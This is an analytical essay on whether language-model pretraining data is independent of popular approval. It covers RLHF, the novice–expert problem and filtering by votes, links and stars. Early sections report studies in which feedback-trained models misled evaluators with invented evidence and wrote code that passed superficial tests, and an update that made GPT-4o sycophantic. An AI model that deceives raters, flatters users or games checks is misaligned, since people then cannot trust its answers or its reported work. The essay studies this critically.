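# Popularity and approval signals in the selection of language-model pretraining data

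## How pretraining text is chosen, and why its independence matters

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Developers train it in stages. In the first and largest, *pretraining*, the network adjusts its internal weights to better predict each next token in a huge corpus of documents. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any text. To do that well, it has had to absorb grammar, facts, arithmetic and a good deal of specialist knowledge, but it has had no training on ratings of its answers. Later stages turn it into an assistant. Usually it first learns to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *Feedback training* then rewards it for answers that human raters, or models used in their place, prefer.

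*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI that was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Training the larger model took about 56 days, about 47 of which were spent on the base model.

The people who choose those trillions of tokens often rely on *approval signals*, which are measurable traces of people liking, choosing or endorsing a text, such as votes, stars or links. The origin of a model's pretrained knowledge matters a great deal if, as some hope, that knowledge can be used to correct popular opinion.

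### How raters come to reward wrong answers

In the standard form of feedback training, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by giving each answer a score. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers while holding it near its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out where this leads in the ideal case (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). If the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, and the reward model scores that answer $r(x,y)$, then after training

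$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. A trait that goes along with high scores becomes more common, and the formula has no separate term for truth. If raters lean towards answers that agree with them, the reward model learns the lean and training amplifies it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program, and compared the verdicts with an answer key that other people had drawn up without a time limit. After feedback training, evaluators approved the model's output more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending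 on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but its correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained model defended wrong choices with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests an evaluator would think to run. The models were small, and the evaluators were at a disadvantage because of the time limit, though people who don't know the subject are at a disadvantage however long they have.

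On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as "noticeably more sycophantic", meaning readier to tell users what they wanted to hear. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

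### The novice–expert problem

Philosophers call the rater's predicament the novice–expert problem, which asks how someone without expertise can tell which expert to trust. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks novices can do somewhat better, and lists five kinds of evidence open to them: the arguments the rival experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. The arguments help less than one would hope, because much of what an expert asserts is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. The novice can still observe how the experts perform, such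 as who meets the other's objections and how readily, but a practised debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than he is.

A rater comparing two answers on a screen has less to go on than Goldman's novice. The answers come without credentials or a track record, and often from the same model. The rater has to judge almost entirely from the text, so they can easily give too much weight to fluency, confidence and agreement with what they already believed.

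Professions ease the problem partly by training people before their clients can reward them. A physician learns pharmacology from teachers and textbooks, years before patients' satisfaction affects the physician's income. Patients may later reward reassurance or a needless prescription, and the physician may give in to them. But the physician's knowledge of the drug did not come from patients, and a patient who suspects flattery can still ask what the physician knows about it. Pretraining seems to play the same role as medical school, since the model learns from text before raters' approval affects its training.

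### The argument from independent education

Set out in steps, with *lay evaluation* meaning the judgment of a text or answer by people without expertise in its subject, the argument runs:

1. Feedback training bends a model's answers towards what raters approve of, whether or not it is true.
2. Pretraining has no rater. The only score is how well the model predicts the next token.
3. So the knowledge a model gains in pretraining formed independently of lay evaluation.
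4. So that knowledge can serve as a check on lay evaluation.

The opening premise overstates the role of preference training in sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks at every stage from base model to release. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Raters' choices are also less uniform than usually described. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average, but that the widest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate.

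*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports two behaviours with different origins. When a prompt contains somebody's suggested answer, every base model tested shifts towards it, and shifts further if the source is a professor than if the source has a bad record. When a user only objects to an answer the model has already given, base models largely keep the answer, while models with later training drop it more often. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, more often than the finished models did, but their objections escalated to arguments with citations, which may account for the difference. Feedback training does shift answers towards the user's view, but in these open models most of that shift was present beforehand. The professor effect is awkward for the argument,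 because it shows base models deferring before any rater has judged their answers. That deference need not come from how anyone selected the text, since people also defer to professors in ordinary writing.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested this conclusion in practice. It gave a base model a collection of unlabelled claims and searched, without human labels, for a set of true-or-false labels that was logically consistent and in which the model could readily predict each label from all the others. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for checking solutions to arithmetic word problems and for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It also worked better than training on crowdsourced human labels when the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers. That last result supports the conclusion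 less than it seems to, because the answer key was itself a majority vote of four human labels. The TruthfulQA result is more relevant, because popular belief is often wrong on the questions in that test.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder datasets and found no unsupervised elicitation technique reliable. On statements from a fact-checking website, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. On arithmetic, a remark that some character agreed with a solution could cause errors. These methods draw out whichever distinction is most prominent in the base model, which is only sometimes the one between true and false. The most prominent distinction presumably depends in part on the model's pretraining text.

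### From web crawl to corpus

Most of that reading comes from the web, and most developers who publish anything about their data start from the archive of Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has saved web pages since 2008. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with three to five billion more added each month. Leading companies increasingly keep their own data secret (Baack, 2024, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*), so most public knowledge of the process comes from open projects. Their methods differ in detail, but *FLUX* (2026) calls the core design "largely homogeneous", and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same sequence of steps as Ettinger and colleagues. The table follows Olmo 3's web text through those steps.

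| Step | What happens | Web documents left | Where approval can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Common Crawl fetches pages, favouring well-linked domains | – | Links |
| Text extraction | Software strips out page code and keeps the text | 252.6 billion | Nowhere obvious |
| Rule-based cleaning | Rules drop spam, adult sites, garbled or repetitive pages and non-English text | 38.8 billion | Blocklists, which record disapproval |
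| Removal of duplicates | Software deletes copies, near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Copying, a signal this step erases |
| Quality filtering | A classifier scores every page | 9.7 billion, now with scores | The texts that serve as models of quality |
| Mixing and repetition | Developers set each topic's share, drop low scorers and repeat high scorers | 3.15 billion | The same scores, now acting as weights |

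Approval enters before any model developer touches the data. Common Crawl cannot fetch everything, and its crawl engineer told Baack that the common claim that it holds the entire web is "absolutely not true". To decide which domains to visit and how many pages to take from each, it has relied since 2017 on harmonic centrality, a measure of how near a domain lies to all the others in the network of links. Common Crawl defines it for a domain $v$ as

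$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(v,u)}$$

where $d$ is the distance in links, so that a directly linked domain adds 1 to the score and a domain two steps away adds a half. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*, confirms on the organisation's behalf that link measures guide the crawler. A link is a faint sort of approval, since people also link to things they despise. Other constraints pull against it as well. The crawler respects sites that refuse it and avoids overloading servers, and Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its page counts.

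The cleaning rules are mostly impersonal, except for the blocklists. Google's C4, an often reused version of Common Crawl, excludes pages containing any word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. According to Baack, this filter also removed innocuous pages from LGBTQ communities.

Removing exact copies alone cut the *CuraWeb* (2026) corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Deduplication also takes away the extra weight that popular documents gain from being copied, since people copy what they find worth copying. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that heavily duplicated documents tend to be better, but they remove the copies anyway and plan to repeat pages with high quality scores later.

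Those scores come from a *quality classifier*, a small model trained to distinguish a *reference set* of texts worth keeping from ordinary web pages. Olmo 3's reference set combines questions and answers from a Reddit forum with several collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Readers vote on the forum's answers, and the chatbots had been through feedback training, so non-experts' judgments influenced both at some stage. Other developers use a language model as the filter.

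Approval counts for less at the mixing step. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and sources, then used their benchmark results to predict the best mixture. Within each web topic, however, the quality score determines whether a page is included and how often it is repeated. In their example, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. About one in eighty of the original web documents contributes anything to the final corpus. Web pages supply 76% of its tokens, and academic PDFs, which are not filtered by a quality classifier, supply another 14%.

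Olmo 3's base model is then trained on a further 100 billion tokens in a stage called midtraining, which is not clearly separate from the later stages. About 6% of that text is instruction data of the kind used in fine-tuning, and nearly as much is synthetic questions and answers based on Reddit.

### The challenge

Nobody rates the model's own output during the main pretraining run, so premise 2 is true as worded. The problem is the step from premise 2 to premise 3, because people's approval helped decide which texts the model would learn to predict and how often it would see them.

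Goldman gives little weight to the agreement of a guru's followers, because they believe whatever the guru believes. A language model may depend on popular opinion in a similar but weaker way if popular approval influenced which texts it was trained on. When such a model agrees with popular opinion, it may partly be repeating that opinion.

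## What it would mean for pretraining to be independent of lay evaluation

A model that learned from popular text may still be worth consulting about popular opinion. Whether it is depends on the kind of independence one wants, and the argument from independent education conflates several kinds.

*Causal independence* means that lay evaluation played no part in producing the knowledge. Pretraining fails this test wherever approval signals helped select the text, but this does not settle whether the knowledge depends on lay evaluation as evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the philosophical debate, follow Jennifer Lackey in separating causal from evidential dependence. A person may hold a belief because of someone else's testimony and yet have different evidence for it. For example, a chemist who took up the subject because of a popular television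 programme does not base an opinion of a solvent on the programme's popularity.

A source has *evidential independence* from lay opinion if its agreement with that opinion is still evidence about whether the opinion is true. Anyone who hopes to check a popular belief against a model needs this kind of independence. If the model would agree with the belief whether it was true or false, the agreement is no evidence of the belief's truth.

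A source can also be independent of one group of people but not another. The voters on a website are not the raters whom a developer hires for feedback training, so the voters can have a large influence on a base model that the raters have not influenced at all. The model's knowledge is then free of the raters' quirks, such as haste or a wish to hear their views repeated, but not of mistakes that voters and raters share. This separation can be incomplete. Olmo 3's reference set includes chatbot conversations, through which some earlier raters probably had a small influence on the selection of pages for pretraining.

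### When a second opinion adds evidence

Goldman gives evidential independence an exact form. Suppose a novice learns that an expert, X, believes a hypothesis H. That is evidence for H to the extent that X was likelier to believe H if it is true than if it is false. Now the novice learns that a second expert, Y, believes H too. By Bayes' rule, the novice should multiply the odds on H by a further factor:

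$$\frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true})}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false})}$$

Y's agreement adds evidence only if the top of this fraction is larger than the bottom. For a guru's blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who adopts only 80% or 40% of the guru's beliefs also adds no evidence if they adopt the guru's true and false beliefs at the same rate. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector* of X.

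The condition allows a good deal of agreement. Two competent eyewitnesses will usually tell the same story because both saw what happened, and Goldman doesn't count that against them. Y can meet the condition by reaching H through a separate route, such as another experiment, or by listening to X's reasons, thinking of objections that X never considered, and accepting H only after answering them. Either way, Y had a chance of catching the error if X was wrong.

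A language model's agreement with the public supports a popular belief only if the model is more likely to repeat such beliefs when they are true than when they are false. How the model came by its answers is not part of this condition, but it matters because it helps us judge whether the model meets it.

### Followers who know whom to follow

*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) accepts that counting supporters is often a bad way to choose between experts, but argues that Goldman's principle is "not in general true" and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. As Alves and Posselt reconstruct the objection, Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed, although a novice's rational confidence may change with each new endorsement. People who repeat a weather forecast may be hopeless at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise.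 Their agreement then gives the novice reason to believe the forecaster.

A small calculation suggests that Coady and Goldman are closer than they appear. Suppose a novice thinks rain and no rain equally likely, and thinks a certain forecaster equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). The forecaster predicts rain, which raises the novice's confidence in rain to 70%. A neighbour who knows the forecaster's record, and who repeats only what good forecasters predict, then repeats the prediction. The novice's confidence should rise to 90%, though the neighbour knows nothing about weather. The neighbour still passes Goldman's test. From the novice's point of view, the neighbour had a 64% chance of repeating a correct forecast of rain and a 17% chance of repeating a mistaken one, because mistaken forecasts come mostly from useless forecasters. So Coady is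 right that a mere follower can add evidence, and the example is consistent with Goldman's inequality. If the novice had already known that the forecaster was good, the neighbour's agreement would have added nothing.

Approval signals could in principle work like the neighbour, since voters who know little chemistry may still recognise who knows the subject. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Climate scientists can tell which colleagues do sound work, so on this account their majority view deserves weight even if most of them rely on a few specialists.

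Coady's book extends a similar defence to rumours. People don't like to look gullible, so they hesitate to pass on what they find implausible, and the community acts as a filter. Alexandra rejects this as a general claim. What hearers find believable can differ from what the evidence supports, and in a group with a shared prejudice it differs systematically. The wide spread of the blood libel, the false accusation of ritual murder against Jews, among antisemitic populations in medieval Europe was no reason to believe it.

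Workplace rumours, on the other hand, tend to be accurate and to become more accurate as they spread. Alexandra's explanation is that the people who hear them care about the subject, several know something relevant, and everyone has a fair idea of who is reliable. Another review of *What to Believe Now*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, makes the related point that people can spread an interesting claim for reasons that have little to do with its truth, so its circulation counts as evidence only if we know something about why they are spreading it. The same applies to votes and links, since an upvote from someone who successfully tried the repair described in a post is better evidence than one from someone who enjoyed the post's joke.

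### Agreement that anyone could have predicted

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes a different test, based on how confidently an observer could have predicted the agreement in advance. If Chad always copies Beth's answers in a logic exam, anyone who knows this and has seen Beth's paper can be certain what Chad will write, so the two papers together provide no more evidence than Beth's alone. Agreement can also be predictable without copying. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which none of them ever misapplies. Even if each of them discovered the method alone, their unanimous verdict deserves 90% confidence, the same as one person's verdict.

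Sources at the other extreme agree only because both are good. If Beth and Chad are each right five times in six, and one being right doesn't change the chance that the other is, Beth's answer warrants about 83% confidence and Chad's agreement raises it to about 96%. If Chad sometimes copies Beth, his agreement raises it to somewhere between those two figures.

The test also works for followers who check their source first. If Chad copies Beth's answer only when he finds her trustworthy, and we don't know in advance whether he will, then his agreement is some evidence for the answer. Once we know that he checked and was satisfied, his approval of Beth is still a reason to believe her, but his copying the answer adds no further evidence.

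Predictability is only a rough general measure, though, as Barnett's own cases show. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it lands on six, when he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, yet he adds nothing to Beth's answer because the die roll has nothing to do with logic. Agreement can also be stronger evidence than it would be from independent sources, as when two students have complementary strengths and almost never make the same mistake. Agreement adds support when disagreement would have been more likely had the claim been false, which is Goldman's condition again. Barnett's test is most useful as a warning that when we could have foreseen that a model would agree with the public on some question, we need a particular reason to be impressed that it did.

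Another of Barnett's examples also applies to language models. Dawn asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may well be the most reliable of the four, but somebody who already knows what the three friends think learns nothing from her. Similarly, a model that faithfully reproduced the balance of popular opinion would inform a person who hadn't yet heard that opinion, but nobody could use it to check whether the opinion was correct.

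In the other example, students never copy but share a teacher. The teacher explains some topics well and others badly, so the students tend to get the same problems wrong. Website voters and hired raters may also make the same errors, since people who have never met can pick up the same misconceptions and the same tendency to favor a confident tone. How far their errors overlap has to be measured, because being different people doesn't guarantee that they err independently.

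### The odds formula

A filter can stand in for the second expert. Someone writes a page asserting H, and the filter keeps the page or drops it. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, states the general rule for any indicator with two states: a high level of a certain protein in the blood is evidence of prostate cancer because it is commoner in men who have the disease than in men who don't. By the same rule, a page's survival is evidence for what it asserts only if the filter keeps true pages at a higher rate than false ones. Call the fraction of candidate pages that a filter retains its *keep rate*. Then

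$$\text{odds of true to false after filtering} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{keep rate of true pages}}{\text{keep rate of false pages}}$$

The fraction on the right has the same form as Goldman's. For example, a thousand pages might each make one claim, with 600 of the claims true and 400 false.

| Keep rate of true pages | Keep rate of false pages | True pages left | False pages left | Odds of true to false |
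|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 600 | 400 | 3 to 2 |
| 10% | 20% | 60 | 80 | 3 to 4 |
| 20% | 10% | 120 | 40 | 3 to 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 60 | 40 | 3 to 2 |

Suppose popular approval determined the keep rates in every filtered row. The surviving pages would then depend causally on lay evaluation to the same degree in each row, but the filter turns a mostly true collection into a mostly false one in one row, doubles the odds in favour of truth in another, and leaves the odds unchanged in the last. Causal dependence can therefore harm the evidential value of a corpus, improve it or make no difference, and one has to know both keep rates to find out which.

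A developer who shows that a filter retains most of the good pages has shown little until we know how many of the bad ones it retains. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found a similar mistake in an attempted proof that experts who decide for themselves are more reliable as a group. The proof compared these experts with a group whose members influence one another, and assumed that both groups were equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it was true. Since the members of the second group agree more often overall, this assumption meant that all their extra agreement was on false hypotheses. If the proof had instead assumed that both groups were equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, its conclusion would have been the opposite. Wright adds that influence can sometimes make a group more reliable, as when two specialists pool what they know to rule out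 an alternative that neither could exclude alone.

A page's survival and its removal can also differ in strength as evidence. Lahno describes three lookouts watching for sharks, each with only a 5% chance of seeing a fin if sharks are there and no chance if they aren't. One lookout seeing a fin outweighs the other two seeing nothing. In the third row of the table, a page's survival doubles the odds that it is true, while its removal lowers them by only a ninth, because the filter discards most true pages too. A claim's absence from a heavily filtered corpus is therefore weak evidence against the claim.

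The formula gives every surviving page equal weight. If developers repeat the pages they favour, as with Olmo 3, the average number of copies should replace the keep rate. The formula also describes only the training text, and a model may learn to rely on some sources more than others.

### A truer corpus and a worse check

A filter can make a corpus more accurate overall and still destroy the model's value as a check on popular opinion. Suppose a corpus covers ten questions, each with 600 pages giving the right answer and 400 giving the same wrong one. The public is right about nine of the questions and believes the wrong answer to the tenth. A filter based on approval keeps 20% of the pages that agree with the public and 10% of those that don't. The share of pages with the right answer rises from 60% to 72% overall, but falls to 43% on the question the public gets wrong.

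On each of the nine questions that the public gets right, 120 true pages and 40 false ones survive. On the tenth, the true pages are the unpopular ones, so 60 true pages and 80 false ones survive. One filter produced both of the table's unequal rows. Over all ten questions, the share of true pages rises from 60% to 72%, so a developer who checked a random sample would be pleased.

Suppose a model gives whichever answer most of its pages give. Trained on the unfiltered pages, it answers all ten questions correctly and disagrees with the public only on the one question the public gets wrong. Trained on the filtered pages, it agrees with the public on all ten. On these questions, it now agrees with the public whether the public is right or wrong, so its agreement is no evidence that the public is right. The numbers are invented, and real models don't count pages so crudely, but the example shows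 how the average accuracy of the text can be confused with its accuracy where the public is mistaken. Any hope of correcting popular opinion depends on the text being accurate where the public is mistaken.

### A student, a library and a school board

The closest human parallel to a model pretrained on approved text is perhaps a student who learns medicine only from bestsellers. Nobody rewards the student for pleasing answers, but the buying public chose the reading list, so the student's knowledge is not causally independent of public approval. Its value as evidence depends on what buyers can find out. People who buy a car repair manual soon discover whether the car starts, and a bad manual may lose its readers. People who buy a book promising a longer life can't easily tell whether it worked, so the student's agreement with popular belief on such subjects is weak evidence that the belief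 is true.

The student does have Goldman's other route to independence. If the books contradict one another, a careful student can notice, weigh their reasons and side with the minority. But a student who reads only the books on the list will miss any correction that none of them mentions.

A library that chooses its stock by borrowing figures is using a weaker kind of approval, since people mostly borrow a book before they know whether it is any good. Suppose people borrow cookery books far more than geology books, but a geology book's accuracy has no effect on how often it is borrowed. The library will end up with few geology books, and they will be about as accurate as the ones it didn't buy. Its readers will learn less geology than they could have, but the popularity filter won't make what they learn less trustworthy. This is the table's last row, in which lay taste determined the selection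 and left the odds unchanged.

Much then depends on how the librarians use the figures. If they buy extra copies of popular titles, an unpopular book that corrects a common error stays on the shelf for anyone who looks. If they discard every book that nobody has borrowed for five years, the correction may be lost entirely. Its keep rate would then be zero, and readers couldn't recover it by reading the remaining books more carefully.

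The school board is the hardest of the three to classify, because experts wrote every textbook it could have chosen. Its members may know little biology, but if they take advice from good teachers and check the authors' standing, they resemble Coady's judges of forecasters, and their choice may be better than a random one. Suppose instead that they pick the book whose chapter on evolution comes closest to local belief. A choice among four books conveys at most two bits of information, equivalent to the answers to two yes-or-no questions, so the board cannot have shaped everything in the book. If all four books say the same about cell division, the quality of that chapter depends on its authors and not on the board. But anyone who knew how the board would choose could have predicted that the book would lean towards local opinion on evolution, so the book's agreement with that opinion is no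 evidence that the opinion is true. Barnett insists for this sort of reason that we should assess individual opinions for dependence, not whole sources.

Moving the school board to another town makes little difference if both towns hold the same mistaken view of evolution. A parent might see the textbook as an outside authority, and it would be one in the sense that neither the parent nor the neighbours had influenced it, but it would still repeat the parent's mistake.

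## Votes, stars and links used directly as filters

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, on web pages linked from Reddit, a large discussion site where users vote each other's contributions up or down. Users call the resulting score karma. Radford, Wu and colleagues built the training corpus, WebText, by collecting every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019).

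Radford and colleagues wanted text on as many subjects as possible. Common Crawl could supply it, but much of what they sampled was unintelligible. Other researchers had avoided this problem by keeping only documents that resembled the test their model would face. Radford and colleagues didn't want to guess what their model would be used for, and hiring people to sort an entire crawl would have cost too much. Reddit's users had already done some sorting for free. The team took 3 karma as a rough sign that people had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", and did not claim that it showed the page was accurate.

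The 3-karma rule yielded 45 million links. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and cleaning up the rest, the team had slightly over 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes of text. They also removed all Wikipedia pages, because many other datasets use Wikipedia and it might have overlapped with their tests. GPT-2 then beat the best earlier results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without being trained on them. It is unclear how much the votes contributed, since the team trained no comparison model on links with less karma. They also didn't report how many links fell short of 3 karma, so the share of links the rule kept is unknown.

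### One vote for a whole page

Three karma is a low threshold, because Reddit credits each new post with an upvote from its own author, so a link needed only two more upvotes than downvotes from everyone else. Those users voted on the link as a whole rather than on any particular claim, but the corpus included the whole page. Some of them will have read only the headline, and some will have upvoted a bad article so that others could see how bad it was.

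Even discerning voters can improve accuracy only so much, because every page they approve keeps its errors. Suppose half the pages are careful, with 90% of their claims true, and half are careless, with 60% true. Three quarters of all the claims are then true, so the odds of true to false are 3 to 1. If the voters pass 20% of the careful pages and 10% of the careless ones, the odds rise to 4 to 1. The voters preferred careful pages by two to one but improved the odds by only a third.

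OpenAI never released WebText, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen recreated it as OpenWebText, with 8,013,769 documents and, like WebText, about 40 gigabytes of data. OpenWebText2, a later copy, adds other languages and more recent years. Its documentation praises Reddit for providing "decentralized curation by design". The standard version keeps the minimum score of 3. A raw version contains all the scraped pages with details of the Reddit posts that linked to them, so a researcher could compare pages on either side of the threshold.

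The curation is less decentralised than it sounds. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, counted about 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText and found that 1% of them supply 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* are the largest, with 1.5% each, and the top ten domains, most of them British, American or Canadian news outlets, account for about a tenth of the corpus. Reddit's users were also an unusual group. In 2016, 71% were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% conservative. The users who vote may differ from the rest.

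Votes can't explain all of this concentration, since big news sites publish a great deal and a page can collect votes only after someone has posted it. The concentration is reassuring in one way, because most Reddit voters are laypeople on most subjects, but much of what they chose was the work of professional reporters and editors. Votes can't change what the BBC reported, but they can influence which of its reports enter the training data. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that the most widely shared articles tend to provoke awe, anger or anxiety. A dull follow-up that corrects an exciting story may therefore be less likely to reach 3 karma than the original story was.

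### Votes on comments

A vote on a Reddit comment judges the text more directly, because the voter has the text on the screen. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe an open corpus of three trillion tokens, about 3% of which come from Reddit. They dropped comments with fewer than 3 votes (upvotes minus downvotes), comments shorter than 500 characters, and everything from some 26,000 banned or sexually explicit forums.

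They cite WebText as a precedent and give two other reasons. Low-scoring comments are more likely to sit deep in a long exchange, and more likely to lead to emotionally charged argument. Both are reasonable grounds for filtering a corpus, but neither concerns truth, and filtering for the first may remove corrections. A correction is usually a reply to the claim it corrects, so it sits deeper in the thread, where fewer people see it and vote on it. If a popular comment repeats a medical myth and a nurse corrects it an hour later, the filter may keep the myth and remove the correction because it got only two votes.

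Soldaini and colleagues also treated every Reddit comment as a separate document, which makes this worse. They chose this arrangement because it gave the best benchmark results of the several they tested. A correction that passes the vote rule is therefore separated from the claim it answers. The model can still learn from both, since the same dispute may appear elsewhere in its training data, but these documents don't show that one was a reply to the other.

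### Votes that follow other votes

Voters on these sites can usually see how others have voted, so a score of 10 doesn't represent ten independent judgments. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published an experiment in *Science* on how existing votes influence later ones. On a social news site, they randomly assigned new comments to receive an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither, so the comments in each group should have been about equally good.

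According to the researchers' summary, reproduced in the Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, an artificial upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them. Herding varied by topic and by whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a final score depends partly on which votes came first.

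With a threshold as low as WebText's, a single stray vote matters even without herding. Suppose ten people see a new link, each has a 10% chance of upvoting it, and nobody votes it down. The link has a 26% chance of getting the two upvotes it needs. If one more person upvotes it for no good reason, it needs only one further vote, and the chance rises to 65%. If that stray vote also makes each of the ten people 32% more likely to upvote, as in the experiment, the chance reaches 76%. Most of the increase in this example comes from the low threshold rather than from herding.

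If early luck is unrelated to truth, it raises the keep rates of true and false pages alike and pulls their ratio towards one. The filter is then less useful than its voters' judgment would allow, but it doesn't favour falsehood. Herding is more harmful when early voters share a bias, because it spreads that bias to later votes. Audience size also affects which pages are kept. A link in a forum with a million readers will reach two upvotes more easily than an equally good link in a forum with fifty, so a vote rule thins out obscure subjects, much as the borrowing figures thinned out the library's geology books.

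Popularity carries some information about what people would have chosen by themselves. Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* describes an experiment by Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts in which listeners chose songs. The researchers measured a song's quality by how well it did among listeners who could not see other people's choices. When listeners could see those choices, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other outcome was possible. A very high score may therefore be a fair sign that people like something, but a score of 3 is a much weaker one.

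Even a perfect measure of what people like would not measure accuracy. Salganik and Watts used independent popularity as their standard of quality, which makes sense for songs, since no expert can say that a song is false. Muchnik and his co-authors measured how one vote changes later votes. Neither experiment compared the scores with expert ratings of accuracy, and estimating the keep rates of true and false claims would require that comparison. It would be laborious for most web text but is easier for computer code, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works.

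### Stars on GitHub

On GitHub, a site for sharing code, each project has a *repository*, a folder that holds all its files. Users can star a repository, which both bookmarks it and signals approval. *Public Git Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of 182,014 highly starred repositories, uses "top-rated" and "top-bookmarked" interchangeably and treats the number of stars as a proxy for public awareness and project quality. Developers of code models adopted the same assumption. However, a star applies to the whole repository, just as a vote on a link applies to the whole linked page, so excellent and careless files in the same repository have the same star count.

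Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption directly in *SantaCoder*. They trained one model of 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network) on 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript with near-duplicates removed, and another on only the files from repositories with at least 5 stars. They chose 5 because they doubted that fewer stars showed any popularity. More than 40% of the files in the full dataset came from repositories with no stars, and the filter removed over 60% of the data.

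The effect was measured by having each model write short functions from descriptions and running them against hidden tests. The main score was the share of problems a model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The star rule lowered this score by 3 to 6 percentage points across the three languages and two sets of problems. In a second test, each model was given a working program with one line missing and had to reproduce that line exactly.

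| Language | All the code | Code with 5 or more stars | Missing lines restored, trained on all the code | Missing lines restored, trained on starred code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 110 GB | 35.8 GB | 64% | 54% |
| JavaScript | 82.7 GB | 20.8 GB | 61% | 57% |
| Python | 75.6 GB | 26.6 GB | 42% | 37% |

The first test is the better guide to correctness. In the second, another AI model wrote the programs with the missing lines, so the tested model's score partly reflects how similarly the two models write code.

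Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that the star-filtered data was worse as well as scarcer. Both models trained on 118 billion tokens in total, so the one with less code repeated it more often, which could have hurt its performance. But it fell behind early in training, when repetition should have mattered least. The team also tested three other filters, based on comments, near-duplicates and how efficiently a file breaks into tokens. Those had modest effects, and only the star filter clearly hurt performance.

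Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, repeated the test with two models of 1.5 billion parameters and the same threshold of 5 stars. Again the model trained on unfiltered code did better, although the model trained on starred code had a lower training loss, meaning that its training text was easier for it to predict. Huang and colleagues suspect that starred code is better on average but less varied. When they mapped the two datasets by similarity, the overall distributions were visibly different.

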